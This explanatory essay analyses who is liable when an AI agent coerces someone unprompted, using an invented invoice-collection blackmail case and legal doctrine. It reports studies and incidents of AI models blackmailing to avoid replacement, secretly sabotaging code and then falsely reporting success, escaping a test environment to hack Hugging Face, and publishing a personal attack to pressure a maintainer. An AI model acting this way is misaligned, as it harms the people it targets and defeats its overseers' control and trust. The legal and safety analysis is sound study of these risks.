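# Who is liable when an AI agent coerces someone without being told to

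## The case to be decided and the legal terms it needs

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, a web browser or code. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and chase unpaid bills. Spontaneous coercion occurs when an agent threatens or pressures someone although no human told it to. Agents have done this in tests, and perhaps at least once outside them. Whether anyone must compensate the person coerced is mainly a question of tort law, the part of civil law that decides when one party must pay for another's injury.

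Up to three businesses are involved in building and running an agent. The developer trains the underlying model and releases it. The deployer builds that model into a product or service and offers it to others. The operator starts a particular agent and gives it its goals, accounts and permissions.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A software company (the deployer) sells an agent that collects overdue invoices and runs on a model from another company (the developer). A small business with slow-paying clients (the operator) subscribes, connects the agent to its mailbox and tells it to get the overdue invoices paid. At one client, a bookkeeper has the authority to release the money. While searching old mail for anything useful, the agent finds a message in which she explained a missed meeting by mentioning her treatment for alcohol dependence. The agent emails her that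 her employer will learn about the treatment unless she releases the payment by Friday.

Nobody at the three companies asked for this email or saw it before it went out. The bookkeeper does not pay, and the agent never carries out the threat, but she stops sleeping. A doctor diagnoses an anxiety disorder, and she loses her job within a few months. Her losses come to $400,000, of which $100,000 is economic (wages and treatment) and $300,000 is non-economic (suffering). American lawyers distinguish the two because some states divide them differently when several defendants share the blame.

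Nine months before the email, the developer published a system card reporting that the model had resorted to blackmail in tests. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results, known risks and safeguards.

### What each possible defendant controls and knows

The developer controls the training, and only the developer can change the model's tendencies for every customer at once. It also knows the blackmail result best, because it published it. But it does not know about the bookkeeper and cannot see the contents of the small business's mailbox. It may not even know that anyone is using its model to collect debts.

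The deployer picked the model, wrote the agent's standing instructions, and chose to let it send emails without a person approving them first. It knows that its product exists to press people for money, a setting where a threat might well work. A trial would have to establish whether anyone at the company read the system card. Even if no one did, a court may find that the company had constructive knowledge, which means treating it as knowing what a reasonable business in its position would have found out.

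The small business gave the agent its goal and access to the mailbox. It knew the mailbox held private correspondence, and it could have checked the outgoing mail or switched the agent off. It probably knew almost nothing about the model.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes current tort law on AI as depending on how far the user controls the output and how far the developer can foresee the uses and harms. Someone who has a chatbot draft a contract and revises it prompt by prompt controls the result and will usually be liable for its errors. With a fully autonomous system, courts look instead at what the manufacturer could foresee. The invoice agent falls between these two cases because the operator typed one sentence and the agent worked out the rest. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), tort law has trouble with agents because the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course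 of action, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

Terms of service may well allocate responsibility among the businesses, but they do not settle who is liable to the bookkeeper. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, reads those for Anthropic's Claude.ai as leaving users fully responsible for what an agent does on their behalf. A clause of that kind can determine which business ultimately pays. The bookkeeper, however, has no contract with the developer, the deployer or the small business. (Her employer owes the small business money, but that is her employer's contract.) She never agreed to a cap on damages or to private arbitration, so neither binds her. But she also cannot sue for breach of contract, so she has to rely on tort.

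### Why she cannot sue the agent

Only a legal person can be a defendant in an ordinary damages claim. People qualify, and so do companies, because legislation lets companies own property, make contracts and appear in court under their own names. No such legislation covers AI systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) finds that tort law everywhere still classes them as objects that cannot bear legal responsibility, however autonomous they become. Even if the invoice agent could be sued, a judgment against it would be worth nothing because it has no bank account or insurance.

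An AI agent "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, so the duty must rest with someone else. The everyday use of the word "agent" obscures this, because in law an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that both sides must consent to this relationship, and a language model cannot genuinely do so. They still find it useful to analyse AI agents by analogy with the law of principals and agents, as other writers do.

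### The kinds of liability

Most of the argument over the bookkeeper's case concerns negligence, which is liability for carelessness. She must prove each element on the balance of probabilities. The defendant must have owed her a duty, meaning an obligation to take reasonable care. It must have breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable business would have done. The breach must have caused her harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. It must also be a proximate cause, meaning that the link to the harm is close enough to make it fair for the defendant to pay. Finally, the harm must be of a kind that the law compensates. English law uses much the same elements.

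Duty is already uncertain for a stranger like the bookkeeper. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that courts will hold developers to a higher standard than everyday users because developers are experts, but it describes their duty as one owed to customers, and she is not a customer. Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm, can come up under duty, breach and proximate cause. The paper identifies foreseeability as the likely obstacle in a suit against a developer, since agents can do harm in ways that are hard to predict.

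For breach, some scholars use an inequality:

P × L > B

P is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss, and B is usually the burden of the precaution that would have prevented it. Suppose one subscription in 10,000 leads to a threat like the one in the invoice case, with a loss of $400,000. The expected loss is then $40 per subscription. If the deployer could have prevented such threats for $10 per subscription, say by having a person review any email that mentions the recipient's health before it is sent, then omitting that review was negligent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars dispute the formula. It also describes B more broadly, as the expected utility of the activity. On that reading, a developer could weigh all the benefits of AI agents, including cures for cancer, against one bookkeeper's illness. On the usual reading, which favors defendants less, a benefit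 counts only if the missing precaution would have hindered it. Checking outgoing debt-collection emails would not hinder a cure for cancer, so the cure would not count.

Product liability depends more on the product than on the seller's conduct. Under the American rules, as Gabison and Xian describe them, a product can be defective in its design, manufacture or warnings, and anyone it injures can bring a claim against any member of the supply chain. A bystander such as the bookkeeper could therefore bring a claim against both the developer and the deployer. The small business would not normally be liable under these rules, because it used the product and did not sell it.

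A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a particular unit, like a cracked bottle. This category fits badly when every customer gets the same model. A design defect looks more promising. Claimants often prove one by showing that a safer design was feasible, and the approval step for sensitive emails is an obvious candidate. A warning defect is harder for her to use because the system card contained a warning of sorts, though it never reached her and would not have helped her if it had. A warning also does not necessarily protect the seller. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the American rule that warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design where the seller could reasonably have designed the risk out.

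All this assumes the agent is a product. Gabison and Xian say software has features of both a product and a service, and they think agents become more like services as they grow more autonomous. Liability for harm from a service usually depends on negligence. But the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, counts software and AI systems as products. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the directive also makes producers liable without fault for defects, including those that arise from learning after deployment.

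Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. If the small business had employed a human debt collector who sent the same email, the bookkeeper could have sued the business without showing that its managers did anything wrong. She would have had to show that the collector acted within the scope of the job. A business is usually not vicariously liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, over whom it has less control.

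The software is neither an employee nor a contractor. Vicarious liability also depends on a wrong committed by someone else, and an agent that owes no duties cannot breach any. A court would have to treat the agent as if it were an employee, or treat its act as the operator's own. Gabison and Xian distinguish vicarious liability from the principal's own negligence in choosing an agent without proper checks or failing to supervise it. The bookkeeper could bring either negligence claim without asking the court to treat the software as an employee, but she would again have to prove carelessness.

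Under strict liability, the claimant need not show that the defendant was careless. Vicarious liability is strict for the employer, and parts of product liability are strict too. American courts also apply strict liability to some dangerous activities and to the keeping of wild animals. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who compared a developer to a tiger owner who put no lock on the cage. This is an argument from negligence, because the owner is at fault for the missing lock. Under the traditional rule, the owner is generally liable even if the cage had a good lock. Lawyers are now asking which rule suits AI agents. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care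 cannot remove the risk that agents will harm third parties.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no known court ruling had addressed coercion by an AI agent acting without instructions. The closest real event happened in February. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) includes a software maintainer's account of an agent that published a personal attack on the maintainer after its code was rejected, apparently to shame the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody knew who owned the agent, so a plaintiff would have had trouble naming a defendant. A commenter also doubted that the agent had acted alone.

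In a related case, a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. The bookkeeper could cite the court's decision to treat a system's output as the company's own. But Google set up its system to publish summaries, whereas nobody set up the invoice agent to make threats.

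The American lawsuits are closer to the case to be decided on autonomy, but further from it on the type of harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A public interest law group sued on September 29, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the claim rests on California's computer crime statute, and the group relies on a second California law to counter the argument that the agents did the hacking. Under that law, in force since January, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

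California filed its own case in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The bookkeeper's lawyers would like to make a similar argument from the system card. However, California's claim is still only an allegation, and it concerns hacking during a developer's own tests, with no separate deployer or operator. The state also seeks court orders and penalties, not damages for an injured person.

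Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that it could face claims from customers and users over rogue agents under an uncertain legal framework, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The bookkeeper is neither. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more confident in existing law, arguing that negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools: manufacturers answer for defects, users for careless use, and juries judge what was reasonable. But it concedes that some machine behaviour is hard to attribute to either the manufacturer or the user. Its example is a motorcyclist's suit against General Motors over a collision with a self-driving test car, in which the roles of the safety driver and the automated system were in dispute.

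Some writers would hold the developer liable. *Operational Agency* argues along these lines that when a developer builds a high-risk system, the system's later misconduct is the risk the developer created. Others would hold the deployer or the operator liable, since they chose the task and gave the agent its access. Still others would divide the loss according to how the harm came about, or disregard fault altogether. Much of the disagreement is about how much each of the three businesses should have learned from the developer's published test result.

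## What tests and incidents show about agents that coerce people

The system card in the bookkeeper's case is invented, but Anthropic published a real counterpart in May 2025 when it released its model Claude Opus 4. One section of the 120-page card describes the model blackmailing an engineer in a test. Most of the public evidence on spontaneous coercion comes from that test and later ones. There is much less evidence from ordinary use, and the main example is an agent's published attack on a software maintainer in February 2026.

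### The Claude Opus 4 test

Anthropic's testers had Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The programmer Simon Willison quotes from the section on the test in the model's system card, titled "Opportunistic blackmail". Nobody told the model to threaten anyone, but according to PC Gamer, the testers did instruct it "to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals".

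When the new system shared the model's values, the model threatened in 84% of runs to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system did not share those values. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) notes that when the model had other options, it tended to email pleas to the decision-makers rather than go straight to blackmail. To bring out the blackmail, the testers let it choose only between threatening the engineer and accepting replacement.

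### Sixteen models in a similar test

A month later Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers (Fortune, 2025). In the best-known scenario, the model handles email for a fictional company and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that the company is changing direction, that an executive called Kyle is about to shut the model down, and that Kyle is having an affair.

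Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. VentureBeat reports rates of 65% to 96% for leading models that faced both the shutdown and the change of direction. Some models described the problem in their written reasoning and went ahead anyway. One wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", but concluded that its main directive came first.

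The researchers also varied the pressures on the models. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the company's goals and the model's could produce harmful behaviour on its own. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both. They then restored the pressures and added explicit orders, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage. The orders reduced blackmail substantially, but some models still resorted to it.

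The invoice agent does not fit any of these versions well. Like the model in the version where blackmail almost disappeared, it faces no threat of replacement and has the same goal as the small business. But that model had nothing to gain from threatening Kyle, whereas the invoice agent could gain from threatening the bookkeeper, who is blocking the payment it was told to collect.

### What training changed

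Anthropic's own models no longer show these rates. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced them and traces the problem to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, in which the model had no tools. When put in charge of a mailbox, the model apparently treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in stories often do.

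Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is some evidence for this explanation. This could matter for deployers, who often rename the agents they sell. But the result comes from a single test of an older model, and it may not hold for blackmail.

The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training of different kinds and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

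| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

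Showing the model the reasons for good behaviour worked much better than showing it only examples, which helped little even though they closely resembled the tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude (its statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

How far the improvement carried over to other situations depended on the training. Training on examples that resembled the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests, blackmailed at a rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus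 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods. Training on the advice examples, which look nothing like the tests, gave the best result on the broader audit.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee safety, because they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested scenarios. They also warn that other companies may not get the same results with their methods. A claimant whose agent ran on another developer's model would need evidence about that model.

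### Tests of models from 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They invented workplace situations, had an automated auditor play them out with each model, and read the transcripts. They report four kinds of failure, none of which is blackmail: secretly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabelling data, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

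In the code scenario, an agent works for a fictional research team at an AI company. The team plans to remove part of a model's internal workings, and the agent has already objected. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a key file with zeros so that the procedure would do nothing, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Most other models interfered in some runs but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did in 7 of 20.

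The fraud scenario is closer to the bookkeeper's case because an agent uses private information against someone. Marcus, a startup founder, asks an agent on his laptop to send investors a misleading notice about their final payout. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice, then found stronger evidence that Marcus was hiding a payment to himself and passed facts from his files to a lawyer. After Marcus told it to stop taking actions, it warned the investors not to rely on the notice. The agent harmed Marcus's interests against his orders, but it demanded nothing from him. The invoice agent, by contrast, threatened to disclose a secret but never did.

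These results show that agents built on newer models still sometimes override the people they work for, but not how often the same models would threaten an outsider to get a task done.

### The Matplotlib incident

The February 2026 incident involved Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which people download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the first of four blog posts. The library's maintainers require a human who understands the code to stand behind every contribution. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the request under that rule.

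The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. It went through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published an attack of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the post, the agent called him insecure and prejudiced and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including that "Research is weaponizable".

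Shambaugh gives ordinary reasons for the rejection in his second post. He had set the task aside for newcomers to learn on, and the maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having. The attack did not get the code accepted, but it affected his reputation. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then ran a story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that the site admitted an AI tool had made up.

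Whether this was coercion is open to argument. The agent never offered to hold back or remove the post if Shambaugh changed his mind, so it made no threat in the usual form. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, and Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him. The post could also have been retaliation, with no further aim.

#### Did anyone tell the agent to do it?

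The activity record offers some evidence that the agent acted alone. In his third post, Shambaugh reports that it was active on the coding site GitHub for 59 hours without a long break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. One person could not easily have done that by hand. The agent published the attack eight hours into this period. But the record does not rule out that a human prompted the attack with a short message, and Shambaugh accepted at that stage that someone might have directed it.

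The agent's own comments did little to clarify its operator's role. It wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but only after the incident. In the same exchange, it seemed to say that it had deployed itself.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account in the fourth post. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Supervision consisted mostly of replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After learning that people had reacted badly to the attack, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Taken literally, one phrase in the denial means that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the context suggests that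 the operator left out the word "not".

The operator also shared the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" if humans tried to intimidate it. It contained no order to attack anyone, and its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The operator did not know when the line about standing down, the most combative instruction in the file, had appeared. OpenClaw agents can edit these files, so either the operator or the agent may have written it.

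Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it directly in a chat. As evidence of autonomy, he cites the speed of the research and writing, the difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's, and the agent's later apology. But nobody can verify the operator's story or the personality file, and the operator could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. His estimate looks reasonable, but it rests on judgment. He did not have complete logs of the messages between operator and agent, which would probably settle the question.

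Shambaugh's account also does not establish which company's model wrote the post attacking him. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. Someone in Shambaugh's position who wanted to sue a developer would first have to find out whose model it was.

### Agents that deceived or exposed people without threatening them

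An Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the model posed as someone who knew about the killing. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter removed the tip before it reached detectives.

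A false murder tip could seriously harm anyone it implicated. This one never reached an investigator, so it is better described as a near miss. It also differs from coercion, because the model tried to deceive the police but demanded nothing from them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access and 122 cybersecurity challenges. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reports that in 10 runs the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Most of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and the rest involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade human reviewers to accept malicious code into a public software project. Like Shambaugh, the reviewers could refuse an agent's code. This agent tried to deceive them, whereas MJ Rathbun made refusal unpleasant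 by attacking Shambaugh in public.

*Agents of Chaos* describes another kind of harm. It reports that, while twenty AI researchers interacted with live agents for two weeks, the agents disclosed sensitive information and obeyed people who were not their owners. Such a disclosure could hurt someone as badly as the invoice agent's threat would have if carried out. But it involves no pressure, and in some of the tests researchers were deliberately trying to make the agents fail. The July attack on Hugging Face was much larger than any of these events, but the agents broke into computer systems and did not pressure anyone.

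### From test results to real-world rates

A test result such as 84% is easily misread as the chance that an agent will blackmail someone. The rate in real use is the product of two quantities:

rate of coercion = S × C

S is the share of subscriptions in which the agent gets an opportunity to coerce someone, for example by finding a secret about a person who is blocking its task. C is the share of those opportunities in which it makes a threat. The blackmail tests give the model this opportunity every time, which fixes S at 100%, so they measure only C.

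The example in the previous section used a rate of one threat per 10,000 subscriptions. That rate would result if agents met a suitable situation in one subscription in 1,000 and made a threat in 10% of those situations, or if they met one in only one subscription in 10,000 and always made the threat. Nobody has published a good estimate of S for debt collection or any similar use. A deployer could start estimating S by searching its agents' logs for private information about the people they contact.

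The tests do not measure C very well either. Testers look for scenarios that bring out bad behaviour, and Lynch and colleagues warn that theirs often contain details tailored to particular models. They developed the code scenario largely using Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find a version that would make that model misbehave.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Gemini intervened in 19 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 99% by the statistical method Lynch and colleagues use. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. A tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 10,000, and those runs would have to resemble real use.

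Models can also notice that they are in a test. In the June 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that tests may understate the danger, because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. But the researchers did not control which runs the model took to be real, so the runs may have differed in other ways. A model's written reasoning also does not reliably show what drives its behaviour.

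Later evidence is mixed. In 12 of its 20 runs of the code scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, and found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that takes a real mailbox for a simulation might threaten a real bookkeeper, believing she does not exist. Good behaviour in tests would then be weaker evidence that a model is safe in use, and bad behaviour in obviously artificial tests might be more informative than it seems.

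The missing rate can't be calculated from reported incidents, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Shambaugh understood what had attacked him and had the time and skill to investigate it, but someone who gives in to an agent's blackmail has good reason to keep quiet. Even the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks after its model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

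## Whether a threat that no person intended is a legal wrong

If a human debt collector had sent the bookkeeper the same email, she could have sued and a prosecutor could have brought charges. But most of the legal wrongs that cover such a threat depend on what the person behind it intended or knew, and nobody at the three companies knew about this one. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) listed coercion among the wrongs that artificial agents might soon commit through language, and noted that the law on wrongs such as defamation tends to assume some intention. Negligence requires no intention, but courts restrict negligence claims by people who suffer no physical injury, and the bookkeeper suffered none.

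### What each claim requires

Extortion is a crime, so a prosecutor would have to bring the case. The California Penal Code's *Section 518* (2023) defines it as obtaining property from someone, with that person's consent, by a wrongful use of force or fear. Under *Penal Code section 519*, a threat to expose a secret can create that fear. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 1830. Extortion by Threat or Force* (2025), requires proof that the defendant intended to use the victim's fear to obtain the money and that the victim paid because of the threat. The threat can still be extortion even though the client owed the money, because "a debt cannot be collected by extortion".

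Because the bookkeeper never paid, the charge would be attempted extortion, and a prosecutor would still have to prove intent. The small business intended to get its invoices paid, which is lawful. The deployer intended to sell a debt-collection product, and the developer to sell access to a model. Only the agent, which cannot be a defendant, did anything resembling planning to use the bookkeeper's fear.

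Intentional infliction of emotional distress is the civil claim closest to what happened to her. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1600. Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* (2025) requires outrageous conduct by the defendant, a culpable state of mind and severe distress. Her distress probably qualifies as severe, because the council's *CACI No. 1604* (2025) includes anxiety, humiliation and shame, provided they are not mild or brief. The council's *CACI No. 1602* (2025) defines outrageous conduct as conduct beyond all possible bounds of decency. A person who threatened to expose someone's medical treatment over an unpaid invoice would very likely meet that test. But the companies themselves built, sold and used an agent without enough checks, which looks more careless than indecent.

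She would also have trouble proving the required state of mind, even though this claim does not always require intent. In California, reckless disregard can be enough, and the council's *CACI No. 1603* (2025) extends it to a defendant who gave "little or no thought" to the probable effects of its conduct. A deployer that never considered what its agent might write to debtors' staff could fit that description. But to rely on recklessness, she must also show that the defendant knew she was present when the conduct occurred, and none of the companies knew she existed. New Jersey Courts' *Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* (1999) defines recklessness more strictly, as deliberate disregard of a high degree of probability that distress will follow. English law is stricter still, since the UK Supreme Court held in *Rhodes v OPO* (2015) that recklessness is not enough and the claimant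 must prove an intention to cause physical harm or severe distress.

Duress depends more on the victim's lack of choice than on anyone's guilty mind. A person who signs a contract or pays money because of an improper threat, with no reasonable alternative, can usually cancel the contract or recover the money. American contract law applies this rule even when the threat came from a third party, unless the other party to the contract acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threat, and gave value or relied on the deal. A business might therefore have to return what its agent extracted even if no human meant to threaten anyone. But the remedy undoes a transaction and does not compensate for an illness, and the bookkeeper did not sign or pay anything. Even if she had released the payment, her employer would probably have had little to recover, because it owed the money.

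Defamation requires a false statement of fact that reaches someone other than its subject. The agent's email was accurate and went only to the bookkeeper, so she has no defamation claim. Shambaugh has a stronger claim, because the agent that attacked him published invented details as fact. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, explain that a public figure must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. For a private person, negligence can be enough. A court might have to decide whether the maintainer of a widely used software library is a public figure in a dispute about its code. If not, Shambaugh could use the operator's own account as evidence of negligence, since the operator described barely supervising the agent and not reading the post before it was published.

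A claim for disclosure of private facts requires an actual disclosure, and usually a wide one. In most American states, telling one employer would not be enough. California also requires that the defendant knew, or recklessly disregarded, that a reasonable person would find the publicity highly offensive. The invoice agent only threatened to disclose the treatment. If it had carried out the threat, the bookkeeper would have had a better case in England, where a claim for misuse of private information can succeed over disclosure to a single person.

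### Judging software by objective standards

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin worry that rules based on intention could give companies immunity for whatever their software does. They propose that courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts could instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

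Ayres and Balkin start from the reasons for protecting people who lack a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the speaker was at least reckless about whether the messages would be seen as threatening. Without that protection, people unsure where the legal line falls might censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin respond that software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of prosecution. They also argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

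A company can still censor its software by making a model so cautious that it refuses useful requests. Ayres and Balkin accept that people have an interest in receiving information as well as in speaking, but they see no reason why that interest should justify a more lenient standard for AI than for humans. Their answer is convincing for an email like the invoice agent's, which nobody has an interest in receiving.

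If a court presumed that the agent intended to frighten the bookkeeper, she would still need a rule that makes a company answer for the agent, such as an employer's liability for an employee's intentional wrongs. If the court applied a standard of reasonable care instead, she could sue the companies directly, but her claim would be in negligence. The general duty of care that Ayres and Balkin cite covers conduct that creates a risk of physical harm, and courts compensate distress more readily in intentional torts, partly because the defendant meant to cause it. A reasonable-care standard would therefore spare her from having to prove intention but make it harder to recover for distress. That difficulty matters less in defamation, Ayres and Balkin's main example, because that tort already compensates for harm to reputation.

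Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also favour attributing an agent's conduct to the people behind it. They note that courts have long inferred or constructed intentions, for instance by holding a man to a contract he said he had signed as a joke. In their experiments, AI agents kept pursuing a goal through repeated failures and used deception in negotiations. They conclude that courts can sometimes treat such conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether software has a mind. But they would not attribute criminal intent to the software itself, because it cannot be meaningfully blamed or punished.

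O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, start instead from the agent's conduct. They are concerned with agents that do things that would be illegal if a human did them, and want developers to design agents that obey the law. On that approach, it would matter most that a human could not lawfully have sent the email. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes how liability might follow, with developers having a duty to make agents law-abiding and deployers being strictly liable for agents that are not. It adds that these duties might require changes in the law.

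### Innocent agents

In criminal law, a person who unknowingly carries out a crime for someone else lacks a guilty mind and is called an innocent agent. The person who used them is guilty as the perpetrator. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives the English case of *Saunders and Archer*, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed part of it to their child, who died. The husband, but not the wife, was guilty of murder.

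An AI agent could take the wife's place if its operator had told it to blackmail the bookkeeper. Gervais and Nay accept that the doctrine may fit a less capable AI that someone uses as an instrument of crime. But the doctrine applies only if someone behind the innocent agent has a guilty mind, and in the invoice case nobody does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reaches the same result when a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer is liable, because neither intended the crime. The paper considers the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear criminal liability in only one of the 20 outcomes, where a user deliberately directs an agent to commit a crime.

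American law also allows prosecutors to charge a company with an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, expects attempts to extend this rule to AI agents. The invoice agent was doing its assigned work, and the small business would have benefited. But the rule normally attributes the employee's guilty mind to the company along with the act, and the agent has no guilty mind to attribute. Australian law may offer another route through what *The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls systems intentionality, which allows a court to find a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices. A system that sends debt-collection emails unchecked might show that the deployer was reckless, but it would be weaker evidence that the deployer intended to make threats.

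### Knowing the risk and going ahead

A company might be reckless if it released or used an agent that it knew had a tendency to blackmail people. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay would apply this test to the decision to release or deploy the agent. They argue that growing evidence of how agents behave makes it harder for companies to say they were unaware of the risk. A company that deliberately avoids testing its agent might still be liable, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

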